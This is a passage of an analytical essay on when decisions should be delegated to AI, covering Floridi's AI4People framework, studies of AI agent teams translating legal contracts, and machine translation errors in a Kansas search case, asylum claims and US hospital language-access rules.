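In *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025) had AI agents translate a legal contract. They cite the 2021 reprint, without a page number, when they discuss the ethics of automation. They say Floridi and colleagues urge "extreme caution" about automating critical work and hold that "certain responsibilities should not be delegated to machines". Briva-Iglesias and Dogru give law and healthcare as examples of critical work.

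The first part of this goes well beyond the 2018 text. The phrase "extreme caution" does not appear in the body of the paper, and the word "caution" there mostly concerns the Asilomar warning about upper limits on future AI capabilities. Floridi and colleagues do not single out law and healthcare either. They name diagnosis, along with aviation, as a field in which *deskilling*, the loss of ability through lack of practice, could be dangerous if the AI failed or somebody attacked it. They name automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness as everyday uses in which people may come to regard a "black box" as beyond human understanding, and hence beyond control. They also cite doctors and lawyers as models for the codes of conduct that AI professionals should adopt. They do not propose excluding machines from any field in these passages.

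The second part has more support, since Recommendation 2 assumes that some tasks should not be delegated. But the recommendation is about tasks and decisions, whereas Briva-Iglesias and Dogru write about responsibilities, and a hospital can delegate a task while keeping responsibility for it. The committee of experts also only recommended that someone find out which tasks should not be delegated, while Briva-Iglesias and Dogru's wording suggests that it had already examined law and healthcare and found such tasks there.

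Other writers stay closer to the text. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Chemical Research and Development* and *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* both quote the decide-to-delegate rule with its page number, but they leave out the clause about efficacy that comes next and add a requirement of human oversight from a different source. Three citations are too few to establish a trend, but all three make the framework sound more restrictive than it is.

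By contrast, *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomy Education* proposes four decisions that only people should make, including the final judgment on whether a student passes and permission to restart a high-risk use of AI that was suspended after a serious incident. Its authors warn readers not to treat these as empirically validated universal rules. Still, a teacher could follow the list immediately, whereas decide-to-delegate requires only that somebody choose. But somebody must keep revising the list as the tools change.

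### Agency without intelligence

In 2018 Floridi and colleagues described AI as a new form of "smart agency", but Floridi has since dropped the word "smart". In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that language models work statistically on the form of a text without understanding its meaning, yet act successfully and improve with training. People had always assumed that acting successfully required some intelligence, but in his view AI can do so without any.

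Some of Floridi's evidence is dated, such as his early 2023 example of ChatGPT failing a riddle about "Laura's mother's only daughter". But his thesis concerns how a machine produces a result, regardless of the result's quality. He explained it to Public Seminar (2025) with a jigsaw of a million pieces that a machine assembles on a transparent screen. A person on one side watches Raphael's *School of Athens* appear and assumes that the machine knows what it is depicting. On the machine's side every piece is white, and the machine only works out which shapes fit together. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition of a 2025 Italian book, Floridi (2026) predicts that people will one day say "AI" without expecting intelligence, as they now say "horsepower" without expecting a horse.

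Floridi and Sanders proposed three criteria for agency in 2004. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists them as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability (the ability to learn). An entity can meet all three without free will, mental states or responsibility. In 2025 Floridi introduced the terms *Artificial Agency* and *Artificial Social Agency* to distinguish AI from purposeful animals, ordinary machinery and people with intentions. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses the idea of artificial social agency to study systems that influence one another.

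If Floridi is right, a machine that understands nothing can still do a job well, just as a dishwasher, his own example, gets plates clean. A popular argument against delegation, that machines will do a job badly without understanding it, therefore fails. His thesis also strengthens the case for keeping responsibility with people. A system that understands nothing cannot answer for carelessness, however good its drafts are, while a trainee solicitor who understands the supervisor's instructions can.

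In the DataEthics interview *Bioethics Professor*, the bioethicist Ezio Di Nucci says that we can delegate some control to machines but should not delegate responsibility, because machines are not responsible. In medicine, he separates advice from decisions. A machine may search for possible diagnoses, since it will miss little and probably find too much, but a doctor should then evaluate the results, and the patient should take part in the decision.

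Floridi warns in his book that traditional models of responsibility may not be enough when the "decider" is an AI system that developers, data scientists, users and other AI systems have all influenced. He suggests that responsibility may have to be distributed among these parties, and expects new thinking about strict liability (liability without fault). The 2018 recommendations similarly call for a "clear and comprehensive allocation of accountability to humans and/or organisations". Distributing responsibility can make things harder for the injured person, who may face many defendants, each with a small share. The injured girl in *Woodland* avoided this problem because the duty owed to her was non-delegable.

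Several philosophers dispute the idea of agency without intelligence. van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, holds that language models have some intelligence but questions whether they are agents, a term she would reserve for entities that things can be "up to". *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency, although they are not agents. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers to describe agency as a profile with several dimensions, such as long-term planning and acting for reasons, on which a system can score high or low.

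For a patient or client, the more pressing objection is that Floridi's vocabulary could help a company avoid blame, though he plainly does not want that. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift accountability from the company to an opaque neural network.

### Who "we" are

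In bioethics, the patient whose body is at stake decides. AI4People gives this power to "humans", which allows one person's choice to remove another's. When a hospital board buys software to sort referrals, it uses its power to delegate, but the patient whose referral the software marks as routine has not ceded anything. The same is true of a prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score.

Floridi and colleagues wrote that the capacity to decide is not equally distributed across society, and asked whether "we" are the patient receiving AI or the doctor prescribing it. They answered that we could be either, and that a small fraction of humanity is designing technology that transforms the lives of nearly everyone else. As remedies, they proposed explicability and a system of redress, which might include an AI ombudsperson and compulsory insurance. These would help the patient after a bad decision,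 but would not give the patient a say in whether the hospital delegated it. Only the participatory recommendations give people a say, and they do so for the public as a whole.

Engström and Jebari (2022), in *AI4People or People4AI?*, criticise the framework using the example of Amazon's fulfilment centres, where the use of AI was among the most elaborate anywhere. They see a "disturbing discrepancy" between the relationship of people and AI there and the framework's promises of dignity and flourishing. The 2018 paper had warned that people might change their behaviour in unwelcome ways to suit the routines that make automation work, but a principle does little to restrain an employer who profits from ignoring it.

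Floridi now sounds closer to his critics. He told Public Seminar that the people driving AI development are accountable only to the markets, and that their companies face too little competition to care much about social values. This weakens decide-to-delegate in practice. A court or hospital may formally keep the power to choose, but it has little choice if a handful of suppliers have already decided how the systems work.

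### What counts as an overriding reason

Efficacy is the only overriding reason Floridi and colleagues give for ceding decisions to machines, and they do not say how much efficacy is enough or who should measure it. Software might sort referrals faster but miss more rare cancers, so calling it more effective involves the same kind of value judgment as setting a threshold for cancer screening.

Their concern about underuse is one reason to delegate. Ugo Pagallo, another of the thirteen authors, argued in the Syndicate symposium that the underuse of technology in healthcare may cost Italy between 1% and 2% of its gross domestic product. Floridi called the evidence compelling. The estimate comes from Pagallo's earlier book and deserves caution, because he also puts Italian public health spending at around 9% of GDP, which would make the loss between a ninth and more than a fifth of the health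 budget. Even a much smaller loss would mean patients waiting for care that a machine could have sped up.

People also delegate for worse reasons. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes experimental games in which players could let a language model decide for them. They delegated at least 20% of the decisions in every situation, and over half of the decisions about whether to trust a partner. Players had an incentive to delegate because it spared them from writing a justification, and the authors note that people can also delegate to avoid blame for a selfish choice. The delegation rates alone don't show how many players had that motive, but they are a reason not to treat people's willingness to delegate a decision as a sign that they have good reasons to.

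A rule could guard against this by requiring an institution to record, before it delegates a decision, why it is doing so and what results would make it stop. The decide-to-delegate principle does not require such a record. Explicability comes close, because Floridi and colleagues want us to choose who decides based on knowledge of how the AI would act in our place. Evidence that the AI is effective would still not address a person's claim to a right to a hearing before a human being.

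### Taking a decision back

The autopilot example works because the pilot can still fly the plane. Floridi and colleagues warn about deskilling and require reversibility, but they do not connect the two. If software reads every scan for ten years, the hospital can still switch it off, but it may have nobody left who reads scans well. Researchers have since begun to measure such losses of skill among doctors who work with AI.

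Delegating work to machines can also keep people from acquiring skills in the first place. DataEthics reports that Di Nucci feared poor countries might close training programmes for young doctors to pay for Watson, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment, and then lack the expertise to evaluate its advice. Such a country could override the system in principle, but it would have no doctors to replace it.

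Decide-to-delegate therefore needs a further condition, that the institution keeps enough people in practice to take the work back. A hospital might have its radiologists read a share of scans without machine help. This costs money and reduces the efficiency gain that justified delegating, so the hospital should account for both when it first decides whether to delegate.

Floridi's view of how AI succeeds implies that reversal is even harder. He argues that people *envelop* AI, meaning they redesign its surroundings to suit it, much as a dishwasher works because it encloses the plates in a box built for the purpose. In the Syndicate symposium, Alessandro Blasimme explains that enveloping extends to restructuring institutions, including those in healthcare, so that AI can deliver key services automatically. Blasimme reads Floridi as treating this process as practically irreversible, and takes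 up Floridi's question of whether human beings are its purpose or merely its means.

In reply, Floridi accepted that technological determinism and human agency are in tension. He maintained that the world has crossed a digital threshold, but hoped that people could still shape what follows through better design. That is a weaker power than being able to take a decision back. Once a health service has rebuilt its records, staffing and referral rules around a program, cancelling the contract will not restore the old way of working.

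## AI agents translating a legal contract

In 2025, Briva-Iglesias and Dogru had five systems, two of them teams of AI agents, translate a 537-word legal contract and a 116-word news story from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, and asked professional translators to rate the results. They cite the AI4People framework as a warning about automating critical work, although their own paper is about automating some of it. Legal translation is a useful test of delegation because a client can hand over the whole task at once, yet many countries still require a person to sign for the result.

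### How the agents share the work

Three of the systems translated each text in one step. Google Translate is a neural network trained specifically to translate, GPT-4o is a general-purpose language model, and o1-preview was an early reasoning model that worked through a problem before answering.

Both agent systems used GPT-4o as translator, reviewer and editor, with different instructions for each role. In the *sequential* system, the translator wrote a draft, the reviewer suggested improvements and the editor produced the final text. In the *iterative* system, the same three roles could go through up to three rounds of revision. Since the model and instructions were the same in both systems, Briva-Iglesias and Dogru attribute any difference in quality to the workflow alone. They acknowledge that their iterative system had technical limitations and might have done substantially better with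 more development.

Neither system would count as an agent under the conditions of the AI Agent Index, because the three roles only passed text to one another and could not send the contract to anybody or change anything outside the conversation. The experiment therefore tests delegating a task, and people still decided whether to rely on the translation.

### The ratings

The evaluation began with four automatic measures, which compare a machine's output with a human translation of the same text, mostly by counting shared words or characters. A good translation therefore loses points if it uses different words. Google Translate ranked first or tied for first in seven of the twelve comparisons (four measures in each of three languages).

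The professionals, who had more than ten years' experience, disagreed with that ranking. They rated *fluency* (how naturally the translation reads) and *adequacy* (how faithfully it carries the meaning) from 1 to 4.

| System | Spanish: fluency / adequacy | Catalan: fluency / adequacy | Turkish: fluency / adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 3.67 / 3.81 | 3.33 / 3.56 | 3.56 / 3.64 |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 / 3.83 | 3.39 / 3.67 | 3.64 / 3.50 |
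| o1-preview | 3.64 / 3.92 | 3.69 / 3.94 | 3.69 / 3.86 |
| Sequential agents | 3.56 / 3.78 | 3.44 / 3.75 | 3.58 / 3.64 |
| Iterative agents | 3.72 / 3.86 | 3.61 / 3.72 | 3.44 / 3.56 |

The reasoning model scored highest in five of the six columns of ratings, and the iterative agents scored highest in the other, Spanish fluency. In Turkish, the iterative agents had the lowest fluency and the worst result on all four automatic measures, although GPT-4o on its own scored lower for adequacy. Both agent systems got Turkish terms wrong or used them inconsistently. The iterative system also departed further from the source and mistranslated more sentences.

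The fairest comparison is between the agents and GPT-4o working alone, since all three systems used the same model. The iterative agents scored higher than GPT-4o on adequacy in every language, but by no more than 0.06 points, and they scored 0.20 points lower on fluency in Turkish. Switching to o1-preview improved adequacy by 0.09 to 0.36 points, so on this evidence a better model helped more than adding reviewers built from the weaker one.

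### Whether cost matters

Language model providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. To translate both texts into Spanish, GPT-4o read 865 tokens and wrote 1,226. At the prices of April 2025, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, that cost $0.014. The iterative agents also read one another's drafts and comments, so they read 13,817 tokens and wrote 15,508, which cost $0.189. The two texts had 653 words in total, so the cost per 1,000 words was about $0.02 for GPT-4o and $0.29 for the iterative agents.

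Briva-Iglesias and Dogru conclude in their title that agents may be worth the hype "but not the resources (yet)", and they warn that large deployments could become prohibitively expensive. Although the cost ratio is steep, the sums are small. Sin, Xuan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Solving the Unsolvable* that Hong Kong translated about ten million words of legislation into Chinese before the 1997 handover. At 29 cents per 1,000 words, the iterative agents could translate all of it for about $2,900. Sin and colleagues take 12 cents a word as a minimum professional rate for translation and 4 cents for editing, so a person would charge at least $400,000 to edit the result.

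Thirteen times the expense also means much more computing, so the environmental impact deserves more attention. For a single contract, though, cost is not a serious objection to using agents. The human check is the expensive part, so a client who wants to save money will look for savings there first.

### One wrong clause

The best adequacy score for Spanish was 3.92 out of 4, an average that could include a rating of 1, the worst possible. All the averages in the table are multiples of 1/36, so each probably comes from 36 ratings. If so, the translation lost three points out of 144. The raters may have taken off one point for each of three small flaws, or they may have given 35 perfect ratings and a single 1.

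If the contract says that the supplier "shall not be liable for lost profits" and the Spanish version drops the "not", the translation harms the supplier even if the other 35 segments are flawless. The supplier may discover the mistake only when the customer sues. An average score gives that error the same weight as three slightly awkward phrases.

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, score contract clauses in a way that avoids this. They studied clauses that AI models had drafted, rather than translated, but the problem is the same. Each clause gets a severity score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation) on nine dimensions, such as legal soundness and completeness. The clause's overall risk is its worst score:

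R(x) = max s_d(x)

Here s_d(x) is the severity of clause x on dimension d. A clause that scores 1 on eight dimensions and 5 on the ninth averages 1.4 but has a risk of 5.

Four small, cheap language models drafted 8,956 clauses. When each clause was rated by its worst score, 24% were ready to use, 23% were problematic or potentially unenforceable, and only seven clauses reached level 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote fluently but had the largest share of high-risk clauses, at 28%. These figures call for some caution because other language models did most of the scoring and people checked only about a tenth of the output. Using the worst score would also make lawyers' drafts look worse than using an average would, but it is the better rule for a contract because the other side's lawyer will look for the weakest clause.

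The contract in the 2025 experiment supports only weak conclusions. Its ratings are pooled with those of a news story, and some gaps between systems amount to one mark on one segment, such as the gap in Spanish adequacy between GPT-4o (3.83) and the iterative agents (3.86). Another contract, with longer sentences or terms from a less familiar legal system, could easily change the ranking.

### Larger teams and a Hong Kong judgment

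*Are AI agents the new machine translation frontier?* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025), a pilot study, tested a team of four AI agents on a 2,547-word contract. One agent translated it into Spanish, two reviewed the translation in parallel, one for adequacy and the other for fluency, and an editor agent settled any conflicts between their suggestions. One professional translator rated all the versions. When the agents ran on DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, they scored up to 3.69 for adequacy and beat both Google Translate and DeepL. The same team came last when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

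The pilot did not include DeepSeek R1 translating alone, so it cannot show whether the results were due to the teamwork or the model. Its examples are more informative than its averages. All the agent teams wrote "USD 1,000,000" in Spanish as "1.000.000 USD", while Google Translate left it unchanged and DeepL put a dollar sign in front. The teams also translated "Agreement" consistently, whereas the conventional systems used different Spanish words for it in the same document. This inconsistency matters in a contract because a lawyer may assume that different terms have different meanings.

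Hong Kong's courts work in English and Chinese, but most of its case law exists only in English, and the Judiciary has called translating every judgment "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective". Sin and colleagues built a system in which one agent translates, an annotator marks errors against a list of 30 types, and a proofreader corrects them. They tested it on one criminal appeal judgment of 11,585 words, and human experts rated 25 sentences. The overall score was weighted 0.6 for accuracy of legal meaning, 0.3 for coherence and 0.1 for style. Running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agents scored 9.39 out of 10, against 9.04 for the newer GPT-4o on its own.

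When a human expert replaced the machine annotator but the machine proofreader still made the corrections, the score was 9.30, no better than before. Twenty-five sentences are too few to show which annotator was better, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a person anywhere in the process will improve it. Sin and colleagues also found that the translation often drifted from the original meaning after several rounds of revision. The iterative agents may have had the same problem in Turkish.

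*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2025) describes a later system, built by two members of the Hong Kong group, that uses seven agents to translate a judgment. A coordinator splits up the judgment, one agent looks up terms in the government's legal glossary, and another translates. Four reviewers check meaning, terminology, citations and style, and send the text back until they have no more objections or reach a limit. Removing the glossary lowered one model's automatic score from 81.9 to 77.1, while removing the style reviewer lowered it by less than a point.

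Ten certified legal translators compared the output of this system, running on GPT-4o, with the court's published human translation of the same criminal appeal, without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the agents' translation higher for accuracy, but they rated the official one higher for coherence and style. Sin and colleagues had noticed that the official version translates even the word "judgment" in two different ways, neither of them the official term.

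### What has changed since

All the models in these translation tests are now out of date, and published tests do not yet cover their successors. The existing evidence suggests that general-purpose models have overtaken specialised ones. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of Swiss legal texts, found that the leading general models beat all other systems and that translation quality was consistent across the Swiss languages.

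Translation quality is less consistent in some other languages. *Towards English* (2026) examines translation from English into Mizo, a language of north-east India with few legal texts for a machine to learn from. The researchers adapted an open translation model and checked 230 segments containing legal terms. The most common fault, in 22% of segments, was keeping an English word where the human translator had used a Mizo one, which a reader would notice. In five segments, the model replaced a term such as "accused" with a word of different meaning, and in two it left out a clause. Those seven serious errors affected 3% of the segments, and at that rate a contract with fifty such segments would contain one or two.

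Courts already use imperfect translation tools. In October 2026, India's Allahabad High Court had 100,000 judgments available free in Hindi through AI-assisted translation, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026). Keeping machines out would have protected readers from machine mistranslations, but it would probably have left many of those judgments with no Hindi version at all.

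Current models probably translate contracts better than GPT-4o did, and their advantage over an average human translator will probably grow. Arguments for keeping people in legal translation will therefore get weaker if they rely only on the machines' errors.

### Who signs the translation

None of these systems could certify its work. In many countries, courts and public authorities accept a foreign document only if a sworn or certified translator has translated it and declared the translation complete and accurate. According to *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026), legal systems keep this requirement because it gives them a professional they can hold accountable. ISO 20771, the international standard for legal translation, requires much more than the general translation standard, including formal qualifications and substantial experience in legal work. Certified translators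 may face professional discipline for a bad translation and, in some countries, legal liability.

Certification keeps a person responsible for the translation but doesn't require that person to write it. AI agents could produce the draft, and a translator could then compare it with the original line by line and sign it. Panezi and O'Shea (2023), in *How can we manage the risks and liabilities associated with legal translation*, expect translators to certify machine output and want certification to include due diligence standards. These would help prevent translators from signing after only a nominal review.

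The importance of the signature also depends on the translation's legal effect. In Hong Kong, a translated judgment has no legal status and only the original is authentic, so a mistake in the translation can mislead a reader but does not change the law. But the Chinese and English texts of Hong Kong's statutes have equal status. Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo (2025), in *Translation in the European Union*, note that the EU cannot enforce a regulation against individuals in a member state until it has officially published the regulation in that state's language. Those individuals also cannot rely on one language version alone, because courts interpret EU law in the light of all of them. Parties to a contract can agree which version prevails if the two conflict.

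Confidentiality is another duty that stays with the translator or the client. Biel cites the Norwegian oil company Statoil, whose use of a free online translation service left contracts, dismissal letters and passwords searchable on Google in 2017. Such a leak can't be reversed, unlike a translation error caught before the contract is signed. Running several agents on one provider's model hardly increases the risk of a leak, since the provider already has the text, but connecting them to outside databases or search tools would increase it.

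### The post-editor's position

When a client delegates a draft to a machine, the work left for the translator is often *post-editing*, or correcting the machine's translation. At the rates used in the Hong Kong studies, a translator would earn about $1,390 for translating the 11,585-word judgment from scratch, but $463 for editing the agents' version. The machine translation itself costs 35 cents. Biel points out that clients still tend to expect post-editing to match the quality of human translation. The editor may therefore be responsible for every line at a third of the pay.

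Panezi and O'Shea argue that the law should distinguish a translator who chooses a machine translation tool from a post-editor who receives a draft from a tool someone else chose. The translator exercises professional judgement in choosing the tool and should bear the risk, whereas the post-editor has little control beyond turning down the job. They do not work out how liability should differ, and simply excusing the post-editor would be unfair to the client, who relied on the signature in either case. A better arrangement would let the client recover the full loss from the agency that sold the translation. The agency and the post-editor could then divide the loss according to who chose the tool and how much time the editor had. *Woodland* treated the council and the lifeguard similarly.

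Post-editing is also hard to do well. Errors in older machine translations were often easy to notice because the text read badly, but language models write smoothly even where they are wrong. This encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own better judgement. In a survey of almost 500 institutional translators that Clément-Wilz and colleagues discuss, most agreed that machine translation saves time, but they also complained that its unpredictable mistakes make revision slower. Senior translators were more negative about its effect on quality than junior ones. To prevent *deskilling*, Biel wants students to learn to translate legal texts from scratch before they post-edit any.

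Many contracts never reach a post-editor. Biel cites surveys which found that lawyers in Poland, Greece and Canada trust free translation tools and that many correct the output little or not at all. A team of agents that checks its own draft might well serve these lawyers' clients better.

### Matching human involvement to risk

Carmen Canfora and Angelika Ottmann argued in 2018 that a risk assessment should determine when and how to automate translation, and Briva-Iglesias and Dogru endorse the idea. The "Swiss cheese" in Canfora and Ottmann's title comes from safety research, where each layer of protection is said to have holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In the agent systems above, a translator, reviewer and editor that all run on the same model are likely to miss some of the same errors. A human reader, or even a different model, may be a more useful check than another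 agent running on that model.

Clément-Wilz and colleagues report a proposal by Susan Wright to classify documents by type and decide how much AI to use for each type. The EU's institutions could then accept light editing for an internal memo and require lawyer-linguists to revise legislation. This rule is easy to apply and audit, but a document's type does not always indicate its risk. For example, a routine email may contain an admission of liability, and a long contract may be mostly boilerplate.

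Biel leaves the choice to the translator. Her framework divides the risks of AI into linguistic, technical, legal, ethical and cognitive ones. She expects a competent translator to weigh them for each assignment, decide how much human work it needs and justify that decision to the client. The translator can then allow for a dangerous clause in an otherwise ordinary document. But Biel acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework, and it relies on the judgement of people whose clients are pressing them to work faster for less money. A freelance translator who insists on a full revision may lose the job to one who does not.

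Rules based on document type and the translator's own judgment would work better together. The rules could set a minimum level of checking that cannot be reduced to lower the price, such as having a qualified person compare every binding contract with its source. The translator could then decide where to spend more time, starting with amounts, dates, negations and limits on liability. Clients should also know which level of checking they have bought, because those who cannot read the translation have no other way to tell.

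## Translation and interpreting in courts, asylum cases and hospitals

Unlike the parties to a contract, a driver stopped by the police, a patient leaving hospital or a refugee telling an official why she fled usually cannot choose how carefully somebody checks the translation. Somebody else picks the translator for written text, the interpreter for speech, or the software that replaces them. That person often has power over the driver, patient or refugee, and neither of them can tell whether the translation is right.

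### A search on Interstate 70

On 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Eventually Wolting typed a request to search the car. He remembered Cruz-Zamora answering "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

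American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the government must prove that the consent was specific, free and informed. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, decided on 4 June 2018, Judge Carlos Murguia of the federal district court in Kansas held that the government had not proved this, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

Google Translate translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". The verb *buscar* means to look for something, and when the interpreters used Google Translate to turn the sentence back into English, the result was "Can I find the car?". One of the interpreters, who had reviewed the recording, counted nine times that the driver said he did not understand a question.

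The machine translated badly, but the more serious failure came afterwards, when Wolting himself decided without a sound basis that the driver had agreed to a search. He testified that the driver's answers seemed appropriate to his questions, but a sensible answer about where someone is travelling does not show that he understood a later question about his rights. Nobody had a record of what Wolting typed or what the screen displayed, so the court could not establish which question the "yes" had answered. A current AI model would very probably produce a better verb, and it could save a transcript. But the trooper would still need to find out whether the driver knew he could refuse, and Cruz-Zamora testified that he did not know.

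The government argued that Wolting had relied on the software in good faith, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not check a live interpreter either. This is a fair point about accuracy, since even the two professional interpreters in the case understood one word differently. Where the driver said "¿Cómo?", one wrote "How" in the transcript, and the other testified that it could also mean "What do you mean?". But an interpreter in the patrol car could have asked the driver which he meant.

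Murguia rejected the good-faith argument. He thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had more reliable options. He therefore judged whether the tool was acceptable by what was at stake in the question, much as Canfora and Ottmann recommend for written translation.

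A year earlier, in *Salas Antuna*, a federal court in Texas had accepted a search after an officer used almost the same phrase. The officer had also asked in English and pointed, and the driver had opened the trunk himself, which suggested that he understood. Grosdidier (2019) notes in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* that the police cannot currently expect to summon an interpreter on demand. They may not need one to ask for consent to a search. In an older Kansas case that Murguia discusses, the officer had the driver read a request to search written in Spanish. A qualified translator has to translate such a request only once, and every patrol car can carry a copy.

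Excluding the evidence put the consequences of the misunderstanding on the prosecution. If the police had searched an innocent driver after the same exchange, there would have been no evidence to exclude, and the driver would probably have had no reason to find out what the correct translation was.

### Interpreting good enough for a fair trial

European Union Directive 2010/64 gives suspects who do not speak the language of criminal proceedings the right to an interpreter during police questioning and in court, and to written translations of essential documents such as the charge and the judgment. The state pays for both, even if the suspect is convicted. The interpreting must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, which means that suspects know the case against them and can defend themselves.

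The 2010 directive was plainly written with human interpreters in mind, since it asked member states to set up registers of qualified ones. But its quality standard concerns the result. If a machine could be shown to meet that standard, anyone who still insisted on a person would need a reason other than accuracy.

Suspects may complain that the interpreting is not good enough, but this right is difficult to use because people who need an interpreter usually cannot judge the quality themselves. In practice, they depend on a lawyer who knows both languages or on a recording that somebody can check later. Courts that use translation software should therefore keep a recording of the original speech as well as the translation.

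The United States has no single equivalent, but the Constitution provides some of the same protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025), due process includes making sure that defendants can understand court proceedings, and a language barrier may also impair their rights to confront witnesses and to have a lawyer. In cases that the federal government brings, a statute tells judges to use a certified interpreter, or another person qualified to interpret if no certified interpreter is reasonably available.

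### One pronoun in an asylum claim

Asylum seekers often have to prove what happened to them without witnesses or documents, so officials look for inconsistencies between their accounts. In 2023, the news outlet Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's claim because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who worked with her, found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

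The pronoun error looked like a lie to the court, though professional raters might have taken one point off for it. Translation errors are especially dangerous in asylum cases because the official sees two conflicting statements in fluent English and has no reason to suspect the translation. The driver in the Kansas case had a defence lawyer, a camera recording and two professional interpreters to show what had gone wrong. Asylum seekers in the United States have no right to a lawyer at public expense, and many have no lawyer, recording or professional interpreter to help them show an error.

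The case came from an organisation that supplies human translators, and it does not show how often such errors occur. Human interpreters also confuse pronouns. Whether a person or a machine translates, a sensible precaution is to have the finished statement translated back and read to the applicant before she signs it. A different AI model could do this for a few cents, although a person would be better for languages in which both models are likely to be weak.

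Lawyers in Canada and elsewhere who trust free translation tools may not think to take this precaution, and they may be no better than the client at noticing a changed pronoun.

### Human review in American hospitals

In the United States, section 92.201 of title 45 of the federal regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires hospitals and other health services that receive federal money to provide language help free of charge. The help must be accurate and timely, and it must protect the patient's privacy and ability to make decisions independently.

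For written text, a hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these situations:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Instructions for someone going home with new medicines will usually meet all three conditions, while a notice about car park opening hours will meet none. The rule therefore allows a machine to do the translation but leaves a decision to a human reviewer, as the London hospital does with its discharge letters. Here, however, the reviewer must be qualified in both languages.

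The regulation does not specify when the review must take place. In a letter to health services, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for it "as soon as practicable", according to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. That phrase could allow a hospital to give a patient a machine translation at midnight and have it checked the next morning. This may be better than giving the patient instructions in English, but any errors would be corrected only after the patient had received them. The hospital would at least need a working telephone number for every patient and somebody whose job is to call about corrections.

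HHS describes machine translation as "text based", according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, so the provision on human review does not naturally cover an app that interprets a conversation aloud. A hospital still cannot replace its interpreters with such an app, because a different clause requires it to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs interpreting. But patients may decline language services, and the rule leaves unclear what a hospital should do when a patient prefers the app, perhaps because she does not want a stranger to hear about her pregnancy.

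The section's emergency exceptions let a hospital rely temporarily on an unqualified adult or even a child to interpret if someone's safety is under imminent threat and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The interpreter who arrives later must confirm or supplement what that person communicated. The section does not mention software as a temporary substitute, so a doctor treating a man with chest pain has clearer authority to have his ten-year-old daughter interpret than to use an app. This is odd, because the daughter may be frightened and the app might translate "angina" correctly. An interpreter could also check the app's translation later, just as they would check the child's.

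### Tests on discharge instructions

In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for patients leaving an emergency department, 647 sentences in all. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that about 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause clinically significant harm. For Chinese, that is about 50 sentences, an average of one for every two sets of instructions.

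In 2024, Brewster and colleagues compared Google Translate and ChatGPT with professional translators, using 20 standard sets of discharge instructions for children. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both tools performed about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, evaluators found potentially significant clinical errors in 8% of their assessments of the professional translations, compared with 23% for Google Translate and 33% for ChatGPT.

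The professionals' error rate was well above zero, so a hospital that pays for a human translation may still get errors. The difference between languages matters more for policy. A hospital that tested its software only in Spanish could reasonably conclude that human review was a waste of money, and then harm its Haitian patients by skipping it. In their introduction to a 2025 issue of *Language and Law*, Soltan, Rousi and Ruiz Rosendo write more generally that many systems work well mainly for languages with abundant data, and that users often do not know the original language well enough to notice subtle errors.

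Both studies tested systems that are now out of date, and current models probably make far fewer of these mistakes, including in Haitian Creole. A hospital can check this by repeating the test, which needs only a few dozen real letters and some bilingual clinicians. It should test each language separately and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

Researchers have paid less attention to machines that interpret speech. Only one of the 22 chapters in a 2025 handbook on interpreting and technology is about them, as Fantinuoli (2025) points out in *Interpreting without intelligence*. Errors in spoken interpreting are also harder to study, because nobody can compare the interpretation with the original unless somebody records the conversation.

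### The retreat from language services

American federal policy has moved towards fewer language services and more machine translation. On 1 March 2025 President Trump designated English the country's official language and revoked an order from 2000 that had required federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. In a memo that July, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General encouraged agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows, and to consider the "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money.

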